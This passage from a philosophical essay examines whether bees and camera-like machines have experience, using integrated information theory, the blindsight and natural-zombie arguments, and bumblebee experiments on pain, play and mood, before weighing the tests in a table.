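The 2008 version of the theory calculates how much information a simple photodiode generates. Suppose the photodiode consists of a sensor and a detector, and the detector turns on if the sensor was on a moment earlier. Each can be on or off, so there are four possible earlier states. If we know nothing else, each state has a probability of 1/4, and our uncertainty is 2 bits. If the detector is now on, the sensor must have been on, but the detector could have been either on or off. Two earlier states remain, each with a probability of 1/2, so our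 uncertainty falls to 1 bit. The mechanism has therefore generated 1 bit of information.

Two of these photodiodes, side by side with no connection between them, have sixteen possible earlier states, or 4 bits of uncertainty. If both detectors are on, four possible states remain, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the pair has generated 2 bits of information. Each photodiode generates 1 bit by itself, so the pair generates no more information than the two do separately.

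Two elements that copy each other give a different result. Suppose A and B each take on the state the other had a moment earlier, and A is now on and B is off. B must have been on and A off, so only one of the pair's four earlier states is possible, and the pair generates 2 bits of information. Taken separately, the elements generate none, because each one's present state depends entirely on the other and carries no information about its own past.

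| System | Bits from the whole | Bits from the separate parts | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unconnected photodiodes | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 |
| A million unconnected photodiodes | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A sensor that drives a detector | 1 | 0 + 0 | 1 |
| Two elements that copy each other | 2 | 0 + 0 | 2 |

A larger system can be divided in many ways, and its score depends on the division that makes the least difference, which Tononi calls the weakest link. Two complicated circuits joined by a single wire would therefore have a very low score as a pair. According to the theory, experience belongs to the groups of elements with the highest scores, called complexes. Elements outside a complex can send it signals without contributing to its experience.

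### Why the theory now requires loops

In the third row of the table, a sensor that merely drives a detector scores 1 bit. This was awkward for Tononi, who accepted that a photodiode has a minimal amount of consciousness. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) presents a stricter version of the theory, which requires a system to have both causes and effects within itself. *What Does ‘Information’ Mean in Integrated Information Theory?* describes the procedure. For each mechanism, we calculate the probabilities of past states and of future states given its present state. Then we divide the mechanism into parts, repeat the calculation, and measure how much each set of probabilities changes.

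The ordinary photodiode now scores zero, because nothing inside it affects its sensor and its detector affects nothing else inside it. To score above zero, a system needs a physical loop, so that what each part does eventually affects that part in turn. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, trace this requirement to the assumption that experience is a unified whole. They object that a system without feedback can do the same things as one with feedback, yet under the theory only the one with feedback would have experience.

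Oizumi and colleagues also described a photodiode that passes the stricter test. Its detector turns on when it receives at least two of three possible signals, two from outside and one from a second element, the predictor. In the dark, the predictor is off, so the detector needs both outside signals. Once on, the detector activates the predictor, which sends a signal back. One outside signal is then enough to keep the detector on, so the device in effect predicts that the light will continue. They call this photodiode "minimally conscious". Its experience would hardly be of light, since nothing in the device distinguishes light from warmth or sound.

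The measure has kept changing. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version that picks out the particular past state and future state that a system specifies most strongly. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) argued in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* that a system must also keep alternatives open to itself. A system that makes one state certain has no alternatives, and one that makes every state equally likely specifies nothing, so experience requires a compromise between the two. This apparently disqualifies both the 2014 photodiode and the elements that copy each other, because they follow their rules without exception, unless their parts are somewhat noisy. It is odd for a device's capacity for experience to depend on whether its components occasionally misfire. The revisions also make it harder to believe that the formula follows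 directly from the nature of experience.

### What the comparison with a photodiode proves

Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, criticises the theory's starting point. Tononi observes that a person rules out more alternatives than a photodiode, and concludes that ruling out alternatives is what makes the person conscious. Someone looking into a dark room rules out blue elephants, but Cerullo sees no reason to think that this produces the experience of darkness. Brains can enter many states because their function is to represent many things. Cerullo argues that even if Tononi's principle were correct, it would show at most that integrated information is necessary for experience.

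This is a good objection. A person differs from a photodiode in having a memory, a body, needs and tens of billions of neurons, and the thought experiment gives no reason to choose the number of alternatives over any of these. The camera example has a similar weakness. It plausibly shows that a collection of independent parts is not one subject, but many things that nobody considers conscious also stop working when cut up.

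Tononi and his colleagues reply that the theory explains facts about human brains. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, but people who lose it remain conscious. Its modules work largely in parallel and have few connections to one another, so it should integrate little information. During some seizures, neurons across the brain fire together and the person loses consciousness. The theory's explanation is that the brain then has few alternative states. The theory also inspired a useful medical test, in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure the complexity of the electrical response. The complexity is typically much greater in people who are awake than in those under anaesthetic or in dreamless sleep.

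To show how little this proves, Cerullo invented a deliberately trivial rival theory in which experience is the amount of information that travels in circles. A photodiode has no circular pathways, the cortex has many, and the cerebellum has few, so his theory makes the same predictions as integrated information theory. The medical test does not favor either theory, because it measures the complexity of the brain's response rather than integrated information.

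A more distinctive prediction of Tononi's theory is that a neuron that is not firing still contributes to experience as long as it could fire, but not if a drug has disabled it. Two brains with identical activity could therefore differ in experience. In 2025, a large collaboration that tested the theory against a rival reported mixed results. It did not find the sustained synchrony in the back of the cortex that supporters had predicted from the theory.

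### An insect's score

Insect brains contain many physical loops, such as the ring of neurons in the fly's compass. They therefore meet the requirement that excludes the simple photodiode, and anyone who accepts the theory should expect at least part of an insect's brain to have some experience.

The theory does not imply that the whole brain is one complex. A bee's mushroom bodies, which do much of its learning, spread their input across many small cells that work in parallel, and biologists have compared this arrangement to that of the cerebellum. If the mushroom bodies integrate as little as the cerebellum supposedly does, some of the bee's most impressive learning could happen outside its experience. The compass might be part of the main complex or form a separate one.

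Nobody can compute the value for an insect brain. The exact calculation needs the probability that each possible state of the system will lead to each other state, which researchers would have to find by putting the brain into each state and watching what happened. They would then have to compare the ways of dividing the system. Even if each neuron is either on or off, and we consider only divisions into two parts, there are soon too many states and divisions to work through as the number of neurons grows.

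| System | Units | Possible states | Ways to divide it in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small circuit | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| A slightly larger circuit | 10 | 1,024 | 511 |
| A nematode's nervous system | 302 | About 8 × 10⁹⁰ | About 4 × 10⁹⁰ |
| A fruit fly's brain | 139,255 | A number with 41,920 digits | A number with 41,920 digits |

The real task is harder still, because we would have to repeat the search for every subset of neurons, and for larger units such as groups of neurons, over different lengths of time. Many neurons in a fly's visual system signal by gradual changes in voltage, so treating them as on or off would misdescribe them. A complete wiring diagram does not solve the problem, because it does not include the probabilities.

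Researchers can calculate simpler measures, but Marshall, Findlay and colleagues conceded in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) that nobody has systematically checked them against the theory's own measure. Researchers can also apply the theory to a few recording sites at a time. Angus Leung and colleagues did this in 2021 with electrical recordings from fruit flies, and found that integrated interactions across the brain broke up into isolated clusters under anaesthetic. This fits the theory, but a few sites that each pick up signals from many neurons cannot give a score for the whole brain.

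Bees raise a further difficulty because they live in colonies. The theory holds that if two overlapping groups of elements both integrate information, only the one with the higher score has experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel pointed out the strange result that adding one tiny conscious organism to a person's brain could create a larger complex with a slightly higher score, and the person would immediately stop being a subject. Similarly, if a honeybee colony integrated more information than any of its members, the individual bees would lose their experience to the colony. This is unlikely in practice, since a dance conveys very little compared with what passes between neurons, but a bee's experience should surely not depend on how much its nestmates communicate.

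### What happens inside a computer

For cameras, the most important feature of the theory is that it applies to the physical circuit, not the program. In a research proposal written for a prize, Marshall and colleagues, who support the theory, describe an earlier analysis by members of their group. The group designed a simple computer of 117 units to simulate a system of four units that all affect one another. The computer needed eight steps to work out each change in the small system, but it reproduced the same sequence of states.

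The four-unit system formed a single complex with a high score for its size. The computer as a whole scored zero and broke up into 24 small complexes, each with a low score. When the computer simulated a second system with a very different causal structure, its own structure stayed much the same. Grouping its parts into larger units did not change these results. The computer's design sends signals through a few narrow pathways, so its parts cannot all affect one another directly. Marshall and colleagues argue that making such a computer bigger would not change this.

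On this theory, the bare sensor scores zero as a whole because its elements do not interact. The automatic camera has control loops, but they run through a conventional processor, which would probably break up into small complexes as the 117-unit computer did. One such complex might be a common type of memory cell, in which two gates each keep the other's output fixed. The camera might therefore contain many faint experiences, but they would belong to small pieces of circuitry, and none would be an experience of the picture.

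Software does not make a camera a more integrated system. When a program corrects white balance, it combines readings from the whole picture, but the processor fetches them a few at a time. The tracking camera's learned connections are also numbers that the processor looks up in memory. Adding feedback to the program would not add feedback between physical parts that correspond to those connections. The same applies to the robot camera's model of its body, and even to a complete simulation of a bee's brain. If all these programs run on conventional processors, the robot camera is no closer to experiencing its surroundings than the automatic camera.

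This gives a principled answer to a question that the other criteria left open, because it separates the bee from a robot that behaves exactly like one. But it separates the bee from a type of computer, not from cameras in general. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether neuromorphic hardware, which has physical parts connected somewhat like neurons, could score highly. Some camera chips already have connections of this kind. In the late 1980s Misha Mahowald and Carver Mead built a silicon retina, in which a grid of resistors links each light-sensitive element to its neighbours. The chip only adjusts the image for local differences in brightness, but the theory might give it a higher score than the robot camera, which finds its charger and plans its own movements.

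Cerullo thinks it is a mistake to let the hardware matter in this way. He adapts the argument about replacing neurons with chips by supposing that the replacements contain no processors, and that a conventional computer does all the calculations and sends them instructions by radio. The person would behave as before, but on Tononi's theory their experience would fade or vanish, and they would be unable to mention it. Tononi can accept this, since he denies that behaviour is a reliable guide to experience in machines. Anyone who finds it unbelievable has a reason to reject the theory. However, the objection assumes that the replacements could do everything the neurons did, and Godfrey-Smith disputes this.

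### The conscious grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the most damaging objection in 2014, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He looked for systems that integrate huge amounts of information but do nothing remarkable, and found one in the mathematics that DVD players use to correct errors.

In a small example, the numbers 2, 1 and 3 give the formula 2 + x + 3x², whose values when x is 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 16 and 32. Changing the last of the original numbers from 3 to 4 changes every value, to 7, 20 and 41. Aaronson's version uses a much longer list, with arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. However you divide the list in two, each part strongly affects the other. He calculated that with about 10¹⁴ numbers, the system's integrated information would exceed any plausible value for a human brain.

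Aaronson anticipated two replies. One is that a real circuit could not connect everything to everything, but he pointed out that sparse networks with only about three wires from each gate also integrate information well. The other is that the calculation runs only from inputs to outputs. He answered that the outputs could repeatedly go back in as new inputs.

Tononi accepted the conclusion and made it stronger. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi replied that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it were large enough. An XOR gate is one of the simplest computer components and outputs a 1 when its two inputs differ. A square grid of 10,000 gates has 100 along each side, so cutting it down the middle breaks about 100 connections, and its score is very roughly of that order. A grid of 1,000,000 gates would score about ten times as much, and a large enough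 grid would score higher than any human brain. A single line of gates would score almost nothing at any length, because breaking one connection is enough to divide it.

Tononi argued that science often overturns common sense, and that a conscious grid is less implausible than it sounds. When people stare at a blank wall, they experience a space in which every point has a position and a distance from every other point. He thinks a grid's causal connections have the right structure to produce such an experience. Aaronson replied that seeing a wall is not the same as being one. He added that a rope also looks like an ordered series of points, yet according to the theory, a line of gates has no experience.

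He also thought Tononi was inconsistent about evidence. Tononi counts the cerebellum's low score as a success for the theory because everyone agrees that the cerebellum is not conscious. But almost everyone would also agree that a grid of XOR gates is not conscious. Tononi could reply that the cerebellum case rests on more than common opinion, because removing the cerebellum leaves a person's experience largely intact. However, this shows only that the cerebellum does not contribute to that person's experience. It might have a separate experience that nobody else could detect, so its low score remains unconfirmed.

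Aaronson compares the theory to a thermometer that gives a lower reading for boiling water than for ice. Nobody would conclude that boiling water is cold, because people use cases like boiling water to define "hot". One of his readers, Adam McKenty, replied that people can feel the heat of many things but directly know only their own experience. If people could detect heat only in an electric kettle, they might decide that a frying pan could never be hot because it has no plug.

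McKenty's point is a good reason not to treat intuitions about grids as proof, but neither it nor the human evidence gives any reason to think that grids have experience. Findings about the cerebellum, seizures and sleep could at most show that people need integration to be conscious, not that integration is enough without the other things a living human brain has. Aaronson himself allowed that a high score might be necessary. If it is only necessary, we can still deny experience to the bare sensor and to cameras that run on conventional processors, without saying that a sheet of logic gates feels more than a person does. The bee would then pass this test as far as anyone can tell, and so might a silicon retina, but passing would not establish that either has experience.

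## Do any of these features show that something is felt?

Robots can navigate, bacteria can pursue goals and grids of logic gates can integrate information, apparently without feeling anything. A sceptic might conclude that no observable feature is evidence of experience, because something without experience could always have that feature too. The best support for this view comes from people with blindsight, who guess well about things in a part of their visual field where they say they see nothing.

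### Could bees have blindsight all the time?

Allen-Hermanson (2008), in *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds*, suspects that all of a bee's vision is like blindsight. On his view, bees may be natural zombies, creatures that perceive and learn but experience nothing.

Allen-Hermanson was answering the philosophers Michael Tye and Fred Dretske, who held roughly that a sensory state is an experience if it is ready to feed directly into beliefs and desires. Both thought honeybees qualify, because bees learn and use what they sense to get what they need. He replies that it makes no difference whether we say bees have beliefs. If they don't, the theory implies that they have no experience. If they do, then people with blindsight probably also have beliefs about things in the blind region, so a belief can come from a sensory state that nobody experiences.

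This argument depends on how much people and animals with blindsight can do. They do more than react by reflex, and people improve with practice. In one experiment, people heard an ambiguous word such as "bank" while a related word, such as "river" or "money", appeared in the blind part of their visual field. The hidden word influenced how they understood the spoken one, although they insisted they had seen nothing. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey studied Helen, a monkey who had lost her primary visual cortex. She gradually learned to walk around obstacles and pick currants off the floor, and she sometimes grabbed ahead of a running cockroach to catch it.

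Monkeys cannot say what they see, so Petra Stoerig and Alan Cowey devised a test for monkeys with damage on one side of the brain. The monkeys first learned to touch a spot of light on a screen, and did so accurately on both sides. Later, on trials when no light appeared, they had to touch a white square instead. When a light appeared on the affected side, they touched the square, as if the screen were blank.

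Allen-Hermanson proposes a similar test for bees. A bee would first learn to land on whichever artificial flower lit up. It would then have to fly to a blue pad elsewhere if a flower had lit up, and to a yellow pad if none had. He expects a naturally blindsighted bee to pass the first part and fail the second.

The monkeys' result is persuasive because each monkey used the square correctly for its good side, which shows that it understood the task. A bee has no good side to compare, so if it failed, it might only have had trouble learning what the two pads mean. Passing would not be decisive either, since an engineer could easily make the tracking camera turn on a green lamp when it detects a dog and a red one when it doesn't.

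The main reply to Allen-Hermanson is that blindsight is much poorer than normal sight, and bee vision is not poor in the same way. He accepts that a thirsty person with blindsight will not reach for a glass of water in the blind region, and that people with the condition usually have to be told to guess. Bees visit flowers without prompting, and bumblebees can recognise a shape by touch when they have only seen it before. Blindsight therefore shows that some limited uses of vision can occur without experience, but leaves open whether everything a bee does with its eyes can.

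Allen-Hermanson suggests that people with blindsight may hold back from acting on their guesses because they don't trust guesses with no apparent source, whereas an animal with no other kind of vision would act on them. Helen's abilities give this some support. But it is also unclear whether blindsight always lacks experience. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, thinks that completely unconscious perception is rare, and some philosophers attribute weak experience to people with blindsight. The more an animal like Helen can do, the less certain we can be that it experiences nothing. The natural-zombie argument therefore shows that bees could use their eyes without experience, but gives little reason to think that they do.

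### Tasks that people do better when they are aware

Blindsight also suggests a way to look for experience. If people do certain things worse when they perceive something unconsciously, the ability to do those things might be a marker of experience. Birch's facilitation hypothesis, in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, is that perceiving a stimulus consciously rather than unconsciously helps with a cluster of tasks involving that stimulus, all else being equal. The hypothesis leaves open which theory of consciousness is right, but it can be true only if experience affects what a creature can do.

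Birch discusses three possible members of the cluster. One is learning across a gap in time, as in the experiments on blinking before a puff of air. Another is adjusting quickly when a rule reverses. In 2018 Travers, Frith and Shea showed people arrowheads just before a target appeared on one side of a screen. People who saw the arrowheads learned which side the target would appear on, and adjusted within 100 trials when the researchers reversed the rule. When another image kept people from being aware of the arrowheads, the arrowheads still biased their responses in the direction they pointed, but people did not learn the rule.

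Birch's last example is learning across the senses. Watching someone's lips normally changes which speech sound a person hears, but in one experiment this effect disappeared when people were not aware of seeing the lips. Later research suggested that people can learn links between sights and sounds even when they are aware of neither. Some participants may have heard a sound without recognising it as a word, so the evidence is inconclusive.

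| Task | What bees can do | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Learn across a gap | Honeybees link an odour to sugar about 5 seconds later | Whether they learn how long the gap is |
| Adjust when a rule reverses | Bees switch colours in fewer than 100 trials | Why honeybees seem to get worse over repeated reversals, while bumblebees may get better |
| Link the senses | Bumblebees trained on a cross-shaped scent pattern later prefer a visual cross | How much of the link is learned |

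The first result is weaker than it looks, because the people in the blinking experiments had to learn when the puff of air would come, and only this timed form of learning has a known link to awareness. Bumblebees can learn roughly when to expect a second drop of sugar, after 6, 12 or 36 seconds, but their signal was the first drop rather than a neutral cue such as a tone.

Adjusting to a reversal is also hard to interpret by itself. *Male bumblebees (Bombus terrestris) are more active and behaviourally flexible than workers* (2026) reports that males made fewer errors than workers after a reversal, although both sexes had learned the original colours about equally well. This doesn't show that males feel more than workers do. Differences in skill can have many causes, which is one reason Birch looks for a cluster of abilities rather than relying on a single test.

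He also wants researchers to find a way to hide a stimulus from a bee's awareness, if it has any. They might briefly flash a colour and then show a bright pattern. If the bee could still learn simple associations with the colour but lost all the abilities in the cluster at once, the result would resemble what happens in people. It would suggest that the pattern had hidden the colour and that the lost abilities depended on awareness. When Birch wrote in 2020, researchers had not yet tested how such masking affects these abilities in bees.

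Such a result would still need controls, because a mask might only weaken the signal. If simple learning needs 30 per cent of the normal signal and the harder tasks need 70 per cent, a mask that lets through 50 per cent will stop only the harder tasks, whether or not the animal experiences anything. Researchers would have to compare tasks of similar difficulty and check whether dimming the colour has the same effect as masking it.

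### Trading heat for sugar

Birch's tasks concern conscious perception. Other experiments look for signs of valence, which is how good or bad a state is for the creature in it. Learning to avoid harm is not enough to show valence. Fruit flies can learn in one trial to avoid an odour paired with an electric shock, and *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports that they still remember it 24 hours later. But nematodes also learn to avoid harmful things, and so do rat spinal cords that have been surgically disconnected from the brain.

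Researchers therefore look for responses that change with what else the animal could gain or lose. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested 41 bumblebees in an arena with four feeders. Two feeders always held a 40 per cent sugar solution. The other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group, and each pair was marked with a different colour. All the feeders started at room temperature, and the researchers then heated the pair that always held 40 per cent to 55°C, which is hot enough to harm a bee.

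When all four feeders held 40 per cent sugar, bees made half of their feeding visits to one pair while it was cool and 30 per cent after the researchers heated it. Bees used the hot feeders more when the cool ones held weaker sugar. As the sugar in the other pair got stronger, visits to the 40 per cent feeders fell more steeply when those feeders were hot. Bees landed without feeding an average of 2.45 times on their first trip and 1.09 times on their last, so they had apparently learned to choose by colour or position before sensing the heat or tasting the sugar.

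This trade-off is good evidence against a simple reflex, because the bee's brain has to combine memories of heat and sugar. But the evidence for the crucial difference in steepness was only moderately strong (p = 0.039), and every bee met the cool feeders before the hot ones. Even a clear trade-off would not require feeling. A robot could be programmed to subtract 15 points of sugar for heat, so that a hot 40 per cent feeder scores 25. It would then choose the hot feeder over a cool one at 20 per cent, but not over a cool one at 30 per cent. Gibbons and colleagues say only that their result is consistent with a capacity for pain.

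### A heated antenna

Many writers have claimed that insects never tend their injuries. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, tested this with 82 bees. They touched one of each bee's antennae with either a 65°C probe or an unheated one, or left both antennae alone.

| Treatment | Grooming of the touched antenna in the first 2 minutes | Grooming of the other antenna |
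|---|---|---|
| Hot probe | 6.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Unheated probe | 1.19 seconds | 0.55 seconds |

The effect did not last. Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna more than the other one, but the probe's temperature made no clear difference. The grooming refutes the claim that insects never direct attention to a harmed body part. Whether the bees were in pain is less clear, since a person may also rub a numb or itchy spot.

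Gibbons and colleagues argue that the grooming must involve the brain, because nerves from the antenna run straight there. They also doubt that a spinal reflex could direct a movement to the exact place. But in 1980 Olga Fukson and colleagues reported that a frog with a severed spinal cord could wipe an irritated spot on its foreleg with a hind leg, even when the foreleg had moved. So accurate aim doesn't require a brain, let alone experience, and because reflexes can also run through a brain, the brain's involvement doesn't show that anything is felt.

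### Insects that carry on

In 1984 the biologist Craig Eisemann and colleagues collected cases that suggest insects don't feel pain. An insect with a crushed foot keeps pressing it to the ground as hard as before. Caterpillars go on feeding while parasites eat them from the inside, and a locust kept eating while a mantis ate it. Male mantises can continue to mate while the female eats them.

Some of these cases have other explanations. A male mantis may have no further chance to mate, and badly wounded soldiers sometimes feel little pain until the fighting is over. Some parasites change their host's behaviour. The crushed foot is better evidence, because nothing urgent is happening and most mammals would limp. It suggests that insects lack the lasting soreness that makes a mammal rest an injured leg, perhaps because resting would do little for an adult insect that lives only a few weeks.

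An insect that lacks that kind of pain might still feel brief pain, as a person does when touching a hot pan. Some insects also do react to the aftermath of an injury. Chittka and colleagues cite experiments in which harmful stimuli left fruit flies unusually sensitive to things that had not bothered them before. The evidence from injuries is mixed, and it concerns different species and kinds of harm, so we can infer little about a locust with a crushed foot from a bumblebee that grooms a hot antenna.

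### Playing with balls

Evidence of pleasure would be just as important as evidence of pain. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) gave a colony access to food along a clear path, with loose wooden balls on one side and fixed balls on the other. The balls never led to food. Over 18 days, 45 bees rolled balls 910 times, and one bee did so 117 times. Before their first roll, bees entered the two side areas about equally often. Afterwards, they entered the area with loose balls 1,467 times and the area with fixed balls 952 times.

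The researchers considered several practical explanations for the ball rolling. Bees kept rolling balls after they had found plenty of food, and never put out their tongues while touching them, which suggests they were not looking for food. They rolled balls in all directions, which makes tidying unlikely. Males rolled balls 330 times but did not try to mate with them. In another experiment, 11 of 13 young bees rolled balls, compared with 14 of 33 older ones, a pattern that resembles play in young mammals.

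In a final experiment, 42 bees had access to a blue chamber and a yellow one for equal lengths of time, but only one chamber contained balls. The bees later chose between the two chambers with both empty. They generally preferred yellow, but finding balls in a chamber made them more likely to choose its colour (p = 0.026). So rolling balls, or at least encountering them, was rewarding in the sense that it changed what the bees chose.

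It is harder to show that the bees found it pleasant. Young bees have to learn to handle flowers, so natural selection could have made moving objects attractive to them. They might be attracted because they feel pleasure, as children probably do, but the experiment cannot distinguish pleasure from an unfelt tendency to repeat an action. A 2025 study that Chittka and colleagues also discuss has the same problem. In it, some fruit flies repeatedly went to ride on a small spinning carousel.

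### Optimistic and pessimistic bees

A person in a good mood may interpret an unclear situation more favourably, and researchers have looked for the same effect in animals. In 2011 Melissa Bateson and colleagues trained honeybees to expect sugar after one mixture of two odours and bitter quinine after another. They then shook some of the bees for a minute to imitate a badger raiding the hive. The shaken bees were more likely to treat intermediate mixtures as signs of quinine. In 2016 Cwyn Solvi and colleagues found the opposite effect in bumblebees that had received an unexpected drop of sugar water. These bees approached a cue of an intermediate colour more quickly, unless the researchers had given them a drug that blocks dopamine.

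*Do Insects Have Emotions?* (2017) offers a simpler explanation of the bumblebees' behaviour. Unexpected sugar may increase a bee's motivation to feed, so that it accepts less promising cues. Chittka and colleagues answer that motivation is itself a mental state, but a state can drive behaviour without being felt. The tracking camera follows any object that it gives a dog score above 0.8. If its program lowers that threshold to 0.6 after several successes, it will follow an object that scores 0.7, and we could call the camera optimistic.

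Later experiments have made a change in appetite alone a less likely explanation. In 2024 Olga Procenko and colleagues trained bumblebees to go to one place when they saw a colour that predicted a large reward and to another when they saw a colour that predicted a small one. Bees that had been shaken or trapped more often responded to colours in between by going to the place for the small reward. A loss of appetite alone should have made the bees respond less often rather than change which place they chose. In 2025 José Romero-González and colleagues reported that bumblebees approached an unclear cue more readily after meeting a nestmate that had received an unexpected reward.

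These experiments suggest that something like a mood affects several decisions at once, but research on people suggests that such a state need not be felt. In 2005 Piotr Winkielman and colleagues flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to notice. Thirsty people drank more after the happy faces, although they did not report feeling any better.

Some states that look like misery do not require a brain. After repeated shocks they cannot escape, many animals stop trying to escape even when they can. Chittka and colleagues point out that this also happens in headless cockroaches and in rats with severed spinal cords. They think crickets provide better evidence, because they recover more easily from repeated defeats after receiving drugs that act on serotonin. However, serotonin also affects movement and aggression in insects, so a drug may make a cricket fight again without changing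 how it feels.

### Seeing without caring, and caring without seeing

Evidence that an animal perceives consciously may not be evidence that any of its experiences feel good or bad. If bees consciously saw colours but had no pleasant or unpleasant experiences, burning a bee's antenna would not make it suffer. Some people with damage to certain parts of the brain say they feel pain but do not mind it, so even in humans the sensation can occur without the unpleasantness.

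Tye held the related view that bees have experiences but cannot suffer, because suffering requires awareness of one's own pain. He compared them to a person who is distracted from a headache and, for a moment, does not suffer from it. Allen-Hermanson objects that it is hard to see how a headache could be experienced while nobody was aware of it. The objection seems fair. A creature that cannot think about its pain might also, unlike the distracted person, be unable to turn its attention to anything else.

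Someone can also feel anxious or cheerful without the feeling being about anything, and an insect might have simple moods while its vision worked like blindsight. The biologist Hugo von Buttel-Reepen came close to this view over a century ago. He doubted that bees have more than the lowest degree of consciousness, which for him required imagination and a unified experience, but he thought swarming bees behaved as if they were drunk with joy.

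So if bees passed all of Birch's tasks, we could not infer from this whether heat hurts them. A convincing demonstration that bees feel pain also would not show that they experience colours.

### Signs that somebody designed

Critics such as Adamo argue that engineers could build a robot to do these things and that nobody would think it felt anything. An engineer could make the robot camera avoid a hot charger unless its battery was nearly flat, brush an overheated part for two minutes, and push balls around when it had nothing else to do. The same behaviour in a bee could still be a marker of experience.

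The strength of a behaviour as evidence of feeling depends on why the behaviour is there. Suppose an employee who wants a day off reads a list of influenza symptoms and then describes them to her manager. The list explains her description, whether or not she is ill. If a colleague who has never seen the list describes the same symptoms, illness is a much better explanation. A robot whose designers worked from a list of pain behaviours is like the first employee. Nobody designed bumblebees to look as if they were in pain, so their grooming of a hot antenna is better evidence of pain than the same behaviour would be in such a robot.

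This distinction might just be another way to favour living things, so we should test it on cases that were not chosen to support it. Evolved signs can be as misleading as designed ones. The killdeer, an American plover, drags a wing as if it were broken to lure predators away from its nest. This display evolved because of its effect on those who see it, so it is poor evidence of an injured wing.

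A machine can also produce a sign that nobody planned. In the 2000s Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues put a robot dog on a baby's play mat with objects that it could bite or hit. Its program rewarded it for getting better at predicting the results of its actions, but did not tell it what to do with each object. The robot concentrated on one activity until it stopped learning, then moved on to another. Nobody had programmed this sequence, so it is better evidence than a program written to imitate play. The robot's designers did choose to reward learning, but natural selection may have made learning rewarding for young bees in much the same way.

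Applied consistently, the distinction discounts any sign that exists because it looks like feeling, whether an engineer or natural selection produced it, so it does not favour insects just because they are alive. Bees' ball-rolling and their trade-off between avoiding heat and getting sugar do well by this standard, since bees apparently gain nothing by convincing an observer that they feel pleasure or pain.

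But a sign of feeling that nobody designed may still have evolved without experience. The last common ancestor of bees and people lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had, at most, a very simple brain. Much of their similar behaviour may therefore have evolved separately. A dog's yelp is stronger evidence of feeling than a bee's grooming, because dogs inherited many of the mechanisms behind it from an ancestor they share with us.

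### Does every method assume a theory?

Overgaard doubts that any experiment on insects could settle the question. Researchers can measure experience in people directly, by asking them, or indirectly, through behaviour or brain activity. An indirect measure depends on earlier reports. For example, researchers know that certain eye movements reveal which of two images a person is seeing only because people said what they saw while their eyes were recorded. Insects cannot report what they experience, so nobody can check an indirect measure in them this way. The best researchers can do is use a measure developed in people and assume that it means the same in a bee.

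Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on the theory. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, such as memory, planning and speech. Overgaard notes that if this availability is what matters, insects could have experience, since they seem to have attention and short-term memory. But if the theory requires particular networks at the front of the human brain, insects probably don't have experience. His own theory concerns information that is available for action, and implies that insects very probably have experience. He concludes that studying insects alone will not answer the question, and that we first need to know how experience relates to the brain in general.

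Birch thinks waiting for a complete theory would not help, because theories face a dilemma. The evidence for the best-supported ones comes from people who can report their experiences, and no insect has everything those people have. We cannot tell from global workspace theory, for example, how many of the systems that receive information from the workspace could be missing before experience disappears. A theory with weaker requirements could apply to insects, but its evidence has to come from people who cannot report their experiences, such as children with very little cortex. Birch therefore assumes only that experience helps with certain tasks, and hopes that evidence from many species will lead to better theories.

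Overgaard accepts that this may be the best way forward, but points out that it makes sense only if very different brains can support the same mental states. No result from a bee could prove that assumption to someone who rejects it. But if experience requires the layered cortex that mammals have, then crows and parrots have no experiences, because their brains are organised differently. Few people who have watched a parrot would accept that without a strong argument, and evidence that damage to the cortex changes human experience is not enough.

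## Combining the tests into a judgement

Even if no single test can show that a bee has experience, several imperfect tests together might support a judgement. The table shows how the bee and the four cameras do on the tests considered so far. Some of the bee's entries rely on experiments with flies.

| Test | Bee | Bare sensor | Automatic camera | Tracking camera | Robot camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
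| Responds to light | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perceptual constancy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Functions gained by learning | Yes | No | No | Arguably | Arguably |
| Open-ended learning | Yes | No | No | No | If trained |
| Feedback towards a goal | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Needs of its own | Yes | No | No | No | Limited |
| Allows for its own movements | Probably | No | No | If programmed | If programmed |
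| Model of its own body | Perhaps | No | No | No | Yes |
| Combines needs, senses and memory | Probably | No | No | No | If extended |
| Physically integrated | Probably | No | In fragments | In fragments | In fragments |
| Undesigned signs of feeling | Some | None | None | None | None known |

We need a way to decide how much each entry should count, because the tests concern different things. Just adding up the entries would put the robot camera close to the bee, which would be a mistake. Constancy bears on whether a system represents its surroundings, and having needs of its own bears on whether it acts for itself, but a system might have both and feel nothing. A body model is also more surprising in an insect than in a robot whose engineers supplied it.

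### How much should a feature change our minds?

A feature is evidence of experience if it is more common among systems that have experience than among those that don't. The likelihood ratio measures how much more common the feature is. It equals the proportion of systems with experience that have the feature, divided by the proportion of systems without experience that have it.

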